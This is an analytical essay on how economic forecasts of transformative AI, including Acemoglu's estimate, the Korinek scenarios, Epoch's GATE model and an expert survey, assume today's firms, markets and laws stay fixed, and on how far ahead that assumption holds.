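# Forecasting the Economic Effects of Transformative AI When Firms, Markets and Governments May Themselves Change

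## What does it mean to project AI onto today's institutions?

Economic forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how machines that take over human work will change output, wages and employment. The most ambitious deal with transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Many forecasters predict what AI will be able to do, then calculate how those abilities would affect an economy that otherwise resembles today's, with its companies, salaried jobs, markets and laws. But the Industrial Revolution changed the companies, jobs and laws of its day, and a change of the same size might do so again. How much this would reduce a forecast's accuracy depends on how far ahead the forecast extends and how fast institutions change.

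In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in signing a statement called *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The signatories warn of an economic transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, and they ask for institutions that could steer it (reprinted in Forbes, 2026).

### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was choosing priorities for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and wanted a term about consequences, so an AI system that lacked many human abilities would still qualify if it sped up science enough. Because this definition left a lot to judgment, Karnofsky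 added more concrete tests. AI would pass one if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people. It would pass another if surveillance or autonomous weapons became the main driver of a transition of that size.

Economists have since proposed a definition that statisticians could check. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines AI as transformative if it makes total factor productivity grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average. Total factor productivity is output relative to the combined amount of labour and capital used.

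The two definitions are far apart. Suppose productivity normally grows 1 percent a year, roughly the rate in a rich country, so that the threshold is 3 to 5 percent. At 4 percent, productivity doubles in 18 years instead of 70, and a decade of growth adds 48 percent instead of 10. That decade would be exceptional, but not comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, puts the rise in living standards in advanced economies since the Industrial Revolution at about twentyfold, and productivity growing 4 percent a year would take some 76 years to rise that much. A short boom could therefore meet the productivity test and fail Karnofsky's, while an AI-run surveillance state could do the reverse.

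Other definitions of transformative AI set a higher bar. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an earlier draft of the research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, mentions a proposed threshold of 30 percent output growth a year, about ten times the average of the industrial era. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the term only for machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. The Industrial Revolution definition is the vaguest of these, but it is the most useful for studying institutions because it is the only one that covers law and politics.

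In the productivity definition that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, the three economists list several ways AI could speed up growth. It could bring new goods and production processes, make cognitive labour abundant, or create "novel economic organizations and institutions". A forecaster who holds institutions fixed rules out the last of these by assumption.

### Institutions, organisational forms, and what a model takes as given

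An institution is a rule, formal or informal, that structures economic and political life. An organisational form is a standard way of arranging people and resources to get things done. The salaried job depends on an institution, the employment contract, under which a worker agrees to follow an employer's direction for a certain number of hours and the employer pays for those hours. Much else depends on that contract too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out in their draft that social security, health benefits and unemployment insurance are all built on the assumption that people live mainly from their work.

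The company is an organisational form in which managers direct staff instead of bargaining with an outside contractor over every task. Company law, which lets the firm own property and sign contracts in its own name, is an institution. A court is also an organisation, with judges and clerks, and it runs on procedural rules about who may file a claim, what filing costs and how long the other side has to reply. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond attributes the shape of organisations to a mixture of planning, competition and earlier choices. If competition helped shape them, a technology that changes relative costs will probably reshape them.

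Economists call a quantity exogenous when they feed it into a model as an assumption, and endogenous when the model calculates it. In the older neoclassical growth models, for example, technology was exogenous, and output per person stopped growing once an economy had caught up with it, but actual rich economies kept growing. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* recounts, economists in the 1980s responded by making technology endogenous. In their models, a researcher's new idea makes other researchers more productive, which leads to more ideas.

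Even the seemingly simple measure "share of human tasks that AI can do" has this problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues observe in the draft that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of the tasks that people performed in 1800. People moved on to other tasks, many of them in kinds of organisation that barely existed in 1800, so the list of tasks for measuring automation changed as automation went on.

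### The usual procedure and its alternative

A forecast with fixed institutions lets AI's abilities change but keeps today's institutions and organisational forms. In outline, the forecaster does the following:

1. Project AI's abilities, that is, decide which tasks machines will be able to do and by when.
2. Place those abilities in the present economy, with its occupations, firms, wages and laws.
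3. Read off what happens to output and jobs.

The economist Daron Acemoglu's well-known 2024 estimate of how much AI will add to output over the following ten years follows this outline closely. It uses a task-based model, in which people or machines do each of the many tasks that produce output. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, breaks the number down. Tasks that language models could affect make up about 20 percent of the American wage bill. Only 23 percent of those would be worth automating, a fraction Acemoglu borrows from research on computer vision. That leaves 4.6 percent of the economy. AI saves about 30 percent of labour costs on those tasks, and since labour is about half of total costs, the overall saving is 15 percent. Fifteen percent of 4.6 percent is about 0.7 percent, which is the amount Acemoglu expects AI to add to output over the decade.

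These numbers reflect today's economy. The 20 percent figure is weighted by what employers now pay for each task, and the half is labour's current share of costs. The multiplication doesn't account for a company that drops a task because the department that needed it is gone, or for a new kind of company that never had that department.

The alternative is to forecast changes in institutions along with changes in AI. The forecaster first asks what firms, contracts and courts would look like once people have had time to respond to the new abilities, and then estimates output and jobs. This requires a theory of how each institution changes, and economists' theories of this kind are much weaker than their data on wages. Such a theory could easily be much less accurate than the assumption it replaces.

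In testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Hammond (2023, *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond*) called the failure to make this attempt the "Horseless Carriage Fallacy", after the mistake of thinking about the car as though it "merely replaced horse drawn carriages while holding everything else constant". He said the car reshaped American institutions and the geography of the whole economy.

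Hammond's example of the courts shows why a forecast of how many lawyers will lose their jobs to AI shouldn't assume that institutions stay fixed. If AI can do most of a lawyer's work, and anyone can have a competent AI lawyer for almost nothing, people will bring far more cases, and Hammond expects the volume to overwhelm the courts. The courts would then have to change, perhaps by raising their fees, letting software settle small claims, or restricting who may file. The number of lawyers in work depends on which of these happens, so it can't be predicted just by measuring how well AI drafts a brief. Hammond also asks what the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves around 50 new drug molecules in a typical year, would do with 500 or 5,000. Under present procedures most of them would wait, however quickly AI had discovered them.

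The carriage analogy is persuasive partly because we already know what happened. It gives good reason to expect large indirect effects, but it doesn't help predict their timing or direction. Hammond more or less grants this in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit organisation. He argues that a technological transition should by default bring institutional change of similar magnitude, and adds that nobody in 1611 could have foreseen railways and telegraph networks. If both claims are right, there is reason to distrust a forecast that assumes fixed institutions, but so far no alternative forecast to replace it.

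### Fixed abilities and fixed institutions are separate assumptions

Critics of cautious AI forecasts often conflate the complaint that the forecaster assumes AI will stay roughly as capable as it is now with the complaint that the forecaster assumes firms and laws will stay as they are. A forecaster can make either assumption without the other.

Erdil's essay on AI's abilities, published by the research group Epoch AI, draws its evidence from past forecasts that imagined a better version of the AI of the day. In an influential 2013 study of which jobs computers might take, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne reasoned that computers would do well where a programmer could spell out the procedure. Deep learning, in which a system learns its own procedure from data, overturned that within a decade. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng drew up a table of what AI could and could not do, and it omitted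 question answering, programming and mathematics. Erdil considers Acemoglu's 0.7 percent a reasonable estimate for "LLMs, but better" (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots) but a poor guide to AI ten years on. For forecasts more than a few years ahead, Erdil advises reasoning from how hard a task is in itself rather than from what current systems can do.

That advice is sound, but one can follow it without changing any assumption about institutions. Suppose, in Acemoglu's calculation, that much stronger AI could do 80 percent of tasks by wage bill and that all of them were worth automating. With the same 15 percent saving, output would rise by 12 percent instead of 0.7 percent. The new estimate still assumes today's companies, tasks and relative wages, and it is arguably less trustworthy than the old one. AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth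 Is Science Fiction* explains that economists choose simplifications that do little harm in the setting for which they built a model, and the further they take the model from that setting, the less sure they can be that the simplifications remain harmless. Holding firms fixed does little harm when AI affects a twentieth of the economy, but the estimate depends heavily on that assumption when AI affects four fifths.

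Institutions and organisations can also change when the technology does not. Electric motors were ready for American factories in the 1890s, but, according to the IEA's *What we get wrong about technology*, productivity surged only in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged the factories around them. To forecast that surge, someone in 1900 who knew exactly what an electric motor could do would still have needed to predict how factory layouts would change.

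### Three horizons

Assuming that institutions stay fixed does more harm to forecasts of some periods than of others. It helps to separate the next few years, the transition, and the eventual outcome once institutions have settled again.

Over the next few years, it is often sensible to hold institutions fixed, because legislatures and most companies change slowly. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, presents papers whose contributors had to assume that very capable AI already exists. Their results are therefore conditional forecasts, which describe what would follow if that assumption held without predicting that it will. In one of the papers, companies gain access to an abundant supply of artificial geniuses but at first get little out of them. Geniuses are mainly useful for solving non-routine problems, which most workflows don't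 involve. Managers take time to change those workflows, and until they do, today's firms are a good model of future ones.

During the transition, some institutions have changed and others have not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make this period one of the nine challenges in their agenda. According to Wladawsky-Berger, they ask how AI's spread would be affected if AI advances at a different speed from everything it depends on, and how societies could prepare for sudden mass unemployment. The order of events matters a good deal in this period. Even with identical AI, the economy will be different if a government rebuilds its unemployment insurance before the layoffs rather than after them.

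Present institutions give the least guidance about the eventual outcome. Korinek describes economic history in terms of bottlenecks: before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and labour was cheap. Industry made labour the scarce factor, and wages rose. AI that makes human-level intelligence reproducible would end that scarcity. Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled cases in which such AI arrives within 5 or 20 years, and found that output grows more than tenfold while wages collapse. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, falls towards zero. Whether that means mass poverty or general comfort depends on who owns the machines and what claim everybody else has on the income from them. Those are matters of property law and taxation, so Korinek treats the present system of income distribution as uncertain too.

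Forecasting gets harder over these horizons partly because legislators, judges and company founders have more chances to change something. The technology also moves further from anything economists have data on. And the changes build on one another. If companies begin to rely on AI agents, which carry out multi-step work, including dealing with others, with little supervision, they will press for contract law that recognises what the agents agree to. The new law will then allow companies that could not have existed under the old one. A forecaster who gets the early change wrong will also get the later ones wrong. By the longest horizon, even the quantities being forecast may have lost their meaning, as the unemployment rate would if most adults neither had a job nor wanted one.

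None of the three periods has a fixed length. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Acemoglu deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead because he was sceptical of longer forecasts. That limit is cautious if AI improves slowly. But *We Must Act Now* says AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and if so, a ten-year forecast could extend well into the transition. Alternatively, very capable AI might arrive soon while companies and courts hardly change for decades. A forecast that assumes fixed institutions would then stay useful for much longer than its critics expect.

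## Where do today's institutions enter the main economic models?

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 percent to 30 percent. It attributes the range to three disputes: which tasks AI can take over, whether regulation and inertia will slow its adoption, and whether it can automate research. It also puts the economist Anton Korinek's fastest scenario at 25 times Acemoglu's estimate, but this understates the gap because it divides an annual growth rate of 18 percent by a ten-year total of 0.71 percent (a number from an early draft). When both are expressed as annual rates, Korinek's figure is more than 200 times Acemoglu's.

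Although their predictions differ widely, forecasters mostly assume that firms, markets and ownership will go on working much as they do now. This assumption is easy to miss because it is built into the weights and side conditions of their equations.

### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by approximately

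*share of total costs that goes on those tasks × fraction by which their cost falls.*

Suppose hospitals spend a tenth of their budgets on billing, and AI cuts the cost of billing by a fifth. They can then treat the same patients for 2 percent less. We can calculate this saving without knowing how hospitals rearrange their work afterwards, because a well-run hospital had already divided its money so that an extra dollar did about equal good in every department. Moving a few dollars between departments would therefore gain almost nothing beyond the 2 percent.

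That reasoning is exact only for very small changes in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. It also assumes that the reason for the billing won't change. Hospitals that deal with many insurers need large billing departments. If the country moved to a single insurer, most of the billing would disappear and the saving could approach the full 10 percent. Or insurers might respond to cheaper billing by demanding more paperwork, which could eliminate the saving. The cost share reflects what hospitals spend under the present rules, so a forecaster can't use it to predict either outcome.

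Erdil's rounded version of Acemoglu's sum came to about 0.7 percent. With the published inputs it is

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

or 0.66 percent over ten years. This is a gain in total factor productivity. GDP rises by somewhat more, because firms also invest in extra equipment.

Each of the three numbers depends on how people divide work today. The first, 19.9 percent, is the share of tasks that language models could affect. It comes from ratings of the tasks in current American occupations, so tasks that no occupation yet includes have zero weight.

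The second figure, 23 percent, is the fraction worth automating, and it depends on the size of firms. Building an AI system and fitting it to a task costs about the same whether the system serves one shop or a thousand. A supplier to a whole industry can therefore profitably automate work that a single shop could not. If AI leads to more such suppliers, the fraction will rise even if the technology does not improve.

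The last number, 14.4 percent, is the cost saving on each affected task. It is based on an average labour-cost saving of 27 percent in experiments where people used an AI tool to do a familiar job, such as writing business documents or answering customers' questions. Because the experiments added AI to existing workflows, they could not measure what a company might save by designing the workflow around AI from the start.

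None of this makes 0.66 percent a bad estimate for its intended purpose, because AI affects less than a twentieth of the economy in the calculation.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use the same kind of task-based model but let wages, investment and unemployment respond to AI. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI model Claude, published the working paper in September 2026. Its basic unit is the task instance: reviewing contracts is a task, and reviewing one particular contract is an instance. Total output is

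$$Y_t=\left(\sum_i \omega_i^{1/\sigma}\,y_{i,t}^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is the amount of instance $i$ that the economy produces in period $t$, and $\omega_i$ is its share of spending in 2024, before AI had much effect. Either a worker or a machine can perform an instance, and whichever is cheaper does.

The remaining symbol, $\sigma$, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. At that value, if the cost of a task falls by three quarters relative to everything else, people buy twice as much of it and their total spending on it halves. Tasks that become cheaper therefore make up a smaller share of the economy, and the tasks that remain expensive limit overall growth. Suppose AI did 30 percent of the work that people were paid for in 2024, at no cost. Productivity would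 rise by only about 49 percent under this equation, because people and ordinary machines would still have to do everything else.

A scenario consists mainly of assumptions about five things:

- **Affected mass:** the fraction of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, weighted by their share of pay in 2024.
- **Diffusion:** the fraction of instances of those tasks in which AI actually does or assists with the work.
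- **Gain:** how much AI raises productivity on each of those instances.
- **Automation share:** the fraction of them that AI carries out by itself, without a worker.
- **Reinstatement ratio:** how many new tasks for people appear for every task that AI automates.

Two further settings control how quickly displaced workers find other jobs. The scenarios diverge from a common starting point in mid-2026, when the affected mass is 14 percent and diffusion is 10 percent, so AI has a part in only 1.4 percent of the economy's work.

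| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected mass | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per instance | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **GDP above the no-AI path** | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| **Annual GDP growth (2% without AI)** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Labour share (60% without AI)** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
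| **Unemployment (3.8% without AI)** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues solve their model exactly and use Hulten's theorem mostly for intuition, because the theorem's approximation overstates the rise in productivity. In the substantial scenario, multiplying labour's 60 percent share of income by the affected mass, the diffusion and the gain (0.45 in logarithms) gives 0.032, a productivity rise of about 3 percent. The exact solution is 0.029. In the extreme scenario, the approximation gives 15.5 percent and the full model 13.4 percent.

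GDP rises much more than productivity because automation draws in capital. By 2030 the extreme scenario has 56 percent more capital than an economy without AI, and its GDP is a third higher. Capital owners collect nearly the whole gain, and capital income is 81 percent higher. Total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because labour's 45 percent share of the larger economy equals about 60 percent of the smaller one.

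### The rules behind the scenarios

The weights $\omega_i$ stay at their 2024 values. Spending shares change with costs, which makes the model more flexible than Acemoglu's sum, but they move along a curve fixed in advance by the 2024 pattern. New tasks appear only through the reinstatement ratio. They belong to the occupations that lost tasks and cost the same as existing work there. These tasks give people work but don't let the economy make anything it couldn't make before.

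Firms hardly appear in the model. They hire whichever of labour and capital is cheaper. Korinek and colleagues treat whether AI replaces a worker or assists one as a property of the technology, not as a choice firms make. They say a future version could include differences in firms' ability to adopt AI.

The models represent everything that makes organisations slow as slower diffusion of AI. AI Frontiers gives the example of software that reads medical images. To use it, a hospital must deal with medical device rules, malpractice liability, insurers' payment codes and state licensing boards. Disagreement over such obstacles helps explain why Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while OECD models barely reach 0.5. Models that treat institutions this way allow a licensing board to delay the software, but they leave out the possibility that the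 software puts the board out of business or leads a legislature to replace it.

Customs matter as well as laws. Employers rarely cut pay, so Korinek and colleagues assume that the wage in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) closes only half the gap to its market-clearing level each year. They then rerun the extreme scenario with faster and slower wage adjustment. If wages adjust at once, cognitive pay falls 42 percent below its no-AI path and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages adjust very slowly, pay ends up 2.8 percent above that path and unemployment among these workers reaches 24 percent. GDP is 37 percent above its no-AI path in the first case and 29 percent above it in the second. So with the same AI, how employers set pay can determine whether cognitive workers face mass unemployment or mass pay cuts within four years.

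A less obvious assumption in the model is that the government pays for research out of a tax, and that the research budget is a share of GDP that doesn't respond to AI. So if AI raises GDP by 5 percent, research spending also rises by 5 percent. This is one reason faster innovation contributes so little. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. If AI made research far more profitable, companies would presumably spend a larger share of their income on it. Korinek and colleagues also leave out other links between research and automation, and call their result a likely lower bound.

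The model represents ownership only as a split between wages and capital income, and who owns the capital does not affect any result. In the extreme scenario, the paper calculates that the government would have to transfer about 9 percent of GDP to cognitive workers to keep their income at its no-AI level. That is close to the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare. In a less favorable case, AI progresses as in the substantial scenario but automates more and creates no new tasks, and the supply of capital is limited. Compensating the workers would then take 84 percent of the gain in GDP. Korinek and colleagues leave out political economy and call the question of which institutions could share the gains "beyond our framework".

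### The same assumptions in models of faster growth

*GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, is one of the most detailed models of full automation. Investment pays for chips and for research into hardware and algorithms. Together these determine "effective compute", a measure of computing power that counts a better algorithm as though it were more chips. The fraction of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of the compute used to train the largest model, between a lower threshold and an upper one at which AI can do every task. Automation raises output, part of which is invested in more chips.

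Investment can increase the number of machines doing human work much more than it can increase the number of human workers. As automation nears completion, the economy in *GATE* therefore approaches AK growth, in which output is proportional to capital and growth no longer slows as capital accumulates.

Nobody in Epoch AI's model buys, sells or owns anything. A benevolent planner decides how much to invest and in what, so as to give a representative household the most consumption over time. This arrangement resembles an idealised version of present institutions. A standard result in economics is that trade among competing firms with secure property rights leads to an efficient outcome, provided that all costs and benefits have a price. If households are identical, that outcome is the one the planner would choose. Epoch AI's researchers therefore call their set-up a reasonable forecast if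 the key markets turn out to be competitive. The model assumes perfect markets rather than describing them, so it can't produce prices, wages or interest rates.

The researchers make an exception for research spending. A company that discovers a better algorithm can't charge everyone who benefits, so companies invest less in research than the planner would. The model could therefore be substantially biased towards fast growth. An optional setting corrects for this by dividing the effect of research spending by a number that the user picks. That single number represents the combined effect of patent law, trade secrets and the habit of publishing results, which all influence how much of a discovery's value the discoverer can keep.

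In the model's labour market, displaced workers either move without difficulty to tasks that AI can't yet do or leave the labour force permanently. The range of tasks is fixed. Users can impose a tax on hardware or a cap on the size of training runs, but the model doesn't include the politics that might produce either policy. A list of possible additions to the model includes rules that reserve certain occupations, such as judge and lawyer, for humans.

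Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, goes straight to the end point. In the industrial economy, output is $Y = A\,F(K, L)$, where $A$ is technology, $K$ is capital and $L$ is labour. Once AI and robots can do any human work, this becomes

$$Y = A\,F(K,\ L+M)$$

where $M$ stands for the new machines. Adding $M$ directly to $L$ makes a machine a perfect substitute for a person. As machines multiply, labour stops being scarce, and its value falls with theirs. Korinek then goes through eight challenges for policy, including inequality, antitrust, intellectual property and political stability. These are serious discussions of institutions, but they come after the equation and don't feed back into it. If the collapse of wages led voters to restrict $M$, say, or to take it into public ownership, output would follow a different path from the one that prompted them.

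The sceptic and the optimists disagree about what AI can do and how fast it will spread, but they make much the same assumptions about institutions.

| | Acemoglu | Korinek and colleagues | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Today's, at today's value | 2024 weights, with some new office tasks | One unchanging range |
| Workers | Today's occupations | Two groups of occupations | Move freely or leave work |
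| Markets | Competitive | Competitive | A planner in their place |
| Firms | No internal structure | No internal structure | None |
| Ownership | No effect on the result | No effect on the result | One household has everything |
| Politics | None | None | Policies that the user sets |

### How long the assumptions hold

Most of these assumptions are fairly safe for forecasting output up to 2030 in the modest and substantial scenarios. AI is involved in 4 percent of the economy's work in the modest scenario and 12 percent in the substantial one, so total spending can't move very far from its 2024 pattern. A new kind of company would also have little time in four years to grow large enough to noticeably affect GDP.

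The split between cognitive and other occupations is cruder, but adequate while robots lag behind software. It is less reliable for predicting unemployment. Korinek and colleagues report that when unemployed sales and office workers find a job, it is outside the cognitive occupations 28 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for managers and professionals. Using a single rate for all these workers hides that difference. The rate also comes from US records for 2010 to 2019 and may change when conditions do, as the economist Robert Lucas warned about fitted relationships in general.

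The assumption of competition is already doubtful, because only a few companies sell the most capable models. If they can charge well above cost, their customers save less than these calculations imply, and part of what the scenarios assign to wages goes to the AI companies' shareholders. Over a few years, this probably affects the distribution of income more than the total. Epoch AI's researchers add that a company with market power might hold back a new capability or rush it out, and either would change the pace of automation.

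Leaving politics out is reasonable only while AI's economic effects are small. In the extreme scenario, unemployment triples in three and a half years to 11.9 percent, above its peak after the 2008 financial crisis, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is out of a job. The US Congress expanded unemployment insurance within weeks of the first pandemic layoffs in 2020, and it is hard to believe that no legislature would tax, subsidise or restrict anything while lawyers and managers lost their jobs at this rate. Fixed institutions are therefore a poor assumption for this scenario even to 2030, and the more AI changes the economy, the sooner the assumption fails.

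Over several decades, few of the assumptions would hold, even with slower progress. The weights would become obsolete, as the task list of 1800 has. The structure of firms would matter, because companies founded after AI became cheap would have had time to displace older ones. Ownership would matter most, since most households can live on wages while the labour share is 60 percent but not if it falls towards zero. Some form of property law would very likely survive, but that prediction is too vague to put into an equation.

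### The case for leaving institutions out

The economists who build these models know most of this and have reasons for their choices. Korinek and colleagues state that their scenarios "are not predictions", and they attach no probabilities to them. The scenarios are meant to help people who disagree about AI see which measurable quantity they disagree about, such as how many firms use it or how long a displaced worker takes to find a new job. Korinek and colleagues think it may become clearer within a year or two which scenario the economy is heading for. The scenarios end in 2030, mainly because they leave out robotics, but the early end date also means that the institutional assumptions cause less error than they would in a longer forecast.

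Epoch AI's researchers defend their use of a planner by arguing that any particular market structure might have been arbitrary. I think this is the stronger argument, because it applies to every model here. An economist who replaces perfect competition with three rival AI companies has to decide how they compete, whether they share data centres and what the regulator lets them do. Each decision is a guess, and readers may find it harder to check many guesses than one assumption they know is false.

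Users can change every assumption about AI in the model, but almost none about institutions. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran the answers through their model. They asked what AI will be able to do by 2030, how widely people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long a displaced worker will take to find a new job. No question let respondents say that they expected companies or governments to work very differently by 2030. Among the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median result was a GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, close to the substantial scenario.

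## What do experts forecast when told to assume very capable AI?

The economist Tom Cunningham, formerly at OpenAI, complains that his profession has produced very few forecasts of what strong AI would do. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) points out that most academic forecasts, including Acemoglu's, effectively assume that AI will stop improving. He knew of only two concrete forecasts that allow for full automation, Korinek and Suh's and *GATE*. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected rapid progress in AI but fairly flat economic trends. Forecasts of ordinary growth are hard to interpret, because the forecaster may doubt that AI will advance much or that advanced AI would change the economy much.

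A survey can separate those doubts by telling people what to assume about AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) ran such a survey between October 2025 and February 2026 and reported it in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

### Three scenarios and four sets of answers

The respondents were 69 economists, 27 staff of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. Most results combine the company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts". The questions took eight hours on average. The experts received $100 an hour, but most of the 4,866 contacted didn't take part, and only two of the economists came from the group invited because they were famous, which included Nobel laureates.

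Each respondent considered three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day, and some robots can unload a dishwasher.
- **Moderate:** AI can do nearly all five-day programming jobs and help run laboratories, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days and outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerk.

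Karger and colleagues told respondents to count an ability only if AI could match the cost and reliability of people today. They also said that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely it would be used, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay its use.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 percent, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Respondents forecast the US economy for 2030 and 2050, first with no assumption about AI and then under each scenario. The table gives median forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress, with the forecasts that assume nothing about AI in brackets.

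| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–49 | 3.5% (2.5%) | 5.3% (3.0%) | 4.0% (2.5%) | 4.5% (2.8%) |
| Adults in the labour force | 55.0% (58.3%) | 54.0% (60.0%) | 54.6% (58.2%) | 57.7% (60.0%) |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 80% (75%) | 80% (75%) | 75% (74.5%) | 80% (75%) |

An extra percentage point of annual growth adds up over decades. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' forecasts imply a GDP of $54.7 trillion in 2050 under rapid progress, 25 percent more than in their forecast without that assumption. Labour-force participation would be 4.2 points lower than under slow progress, a difference of about 11 million people at today's population. But the forecast levels of growth, participation and wealth concentration all have precedents. US growth averaged about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, participation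 was below 60 percent in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last held 80 percent of wealth in 1939. Even with rapid progress, the economists expect unemployment of only 6 percent in 2050. Their forecast of growth in the late 2020s under rapid progress, 3.3 percent a year, is far below the 15 percent that Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches by 2030.

### What the economists disagree about

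Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2.5 percent normally and 3.5 percent after rapid AI progress. One gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other 30 percent, so their overall forecasts are 2.6 and 2.8 percent. They disagree only about how likely rapid AI progress is. If instead both put the chance at 10 percent, but one expects rapid progress to bring 3 percent growth and the other 7 percent, they disagree about how that progress would affect the economy.

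To measure what contributes to the spread of the forecasts, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, pooled the distributions and split the variance, a measure of spread, by source. For growth in 2030, more than four fifths of the variance comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. Disagreement about how AI of a given ability would affect growth contributes 16.1 percent, and disagreement about how fast AI will advance contributes only 0.3 percent. For labour-force participation in 2050, these two kinds of disagreement contribute 39.7 and 0.2 percent.

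Cunningham had earlier concluded the opposite: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues present their result as evidence against him, but note that two people who both assume rapid progress may be imagining different AI capabilities, in which case some of the apparent disagreement about economics would be disagreement about AI. They think this effect is small because respondents who departed from the description they were given mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics.

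Another reason for caution is that the share of variance between scenarios depends on how much growth economists expect rapid AI progress to add. They gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance and expected it to add about one percentage point to growth in the late 2020s. That gap produces a variance of roughly 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12, or 5 percent of the total of 2.23, which is very close to the share Karger and colleagues found for all variation between scenarios. If the economists had expected rapid AI to add ten points, the same odds would have made that share about 85 percent, and disagreement about the odds would have mattered far more.

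So AI's speed plays a small role largely because these economists expect AI to have a modest effect, which gives them little reason to argue about when it will arrive. Cunningham's conclusion may still be right about the wider dispute, in which some people expect AI to bring explosive growth and others don't expect such AI to arrive.

### The written reasons

Respondents explained their forecasts in writing, and Karger and colleagues used language models, with human checks, to count the themes. Economists most often explained modest growth by saying that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which raised productivity only decades after they became available. They also mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey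 with academic economists, reports in its shorter account, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, that a number of economists doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

These reasons depend on present institutions to different degrees. Population ageing hardly depends on them, since everyone who will be over 65 in 2050 has already been born. The time it takes to build a power station depends partly on engineering and partly on permit rules, which a legislature can change. Adoption lags depend on institutions much more. A forecaster who expects AI to spread as slowly as electric motors did assumes that existing organisations will still produce most output and will need rearranging, as the old factories did. New companies built around AI could shorten the lag by taking customers from existing ones, or courts and licensing boards could lengthen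 it.

The historical record of growth has the same weakness. It comes from economies in which people did most of the work and firms grew by hiring them, so it is good evidence about economies of that kind. The survey was meant to find out how much can be learned from it about an economy in which machines can do most jobs.

Karger and colleagues didn't ask respondents whether institutions would stay the same. They report that the reasons economists weighed most heavily came more from their general views about economics and institutions than from the AI scenario they had to assume. The median forecasts don't show whether economists expected institutions to change, because an economist could forecast 3.5 percent growth if she expects little institutional change or if she expects new laws to restrict AI severely.

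Some answers suggest an economy organised much like today's. Assuming rapid AI progress, economists expect more than half of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 and workers to receive 45 percent of national income, down from 55 percent in 2025. They expect median household income to be $100,000, only 7 percent above their forecast without the assumption, although GDP would be 25 percent larger. These forecasts suggest that most people would still live on wages and that governments would not redistribute much of the gain. But this is an inference from the medians of separate questions, and possibly no single economist holds this combination of views.

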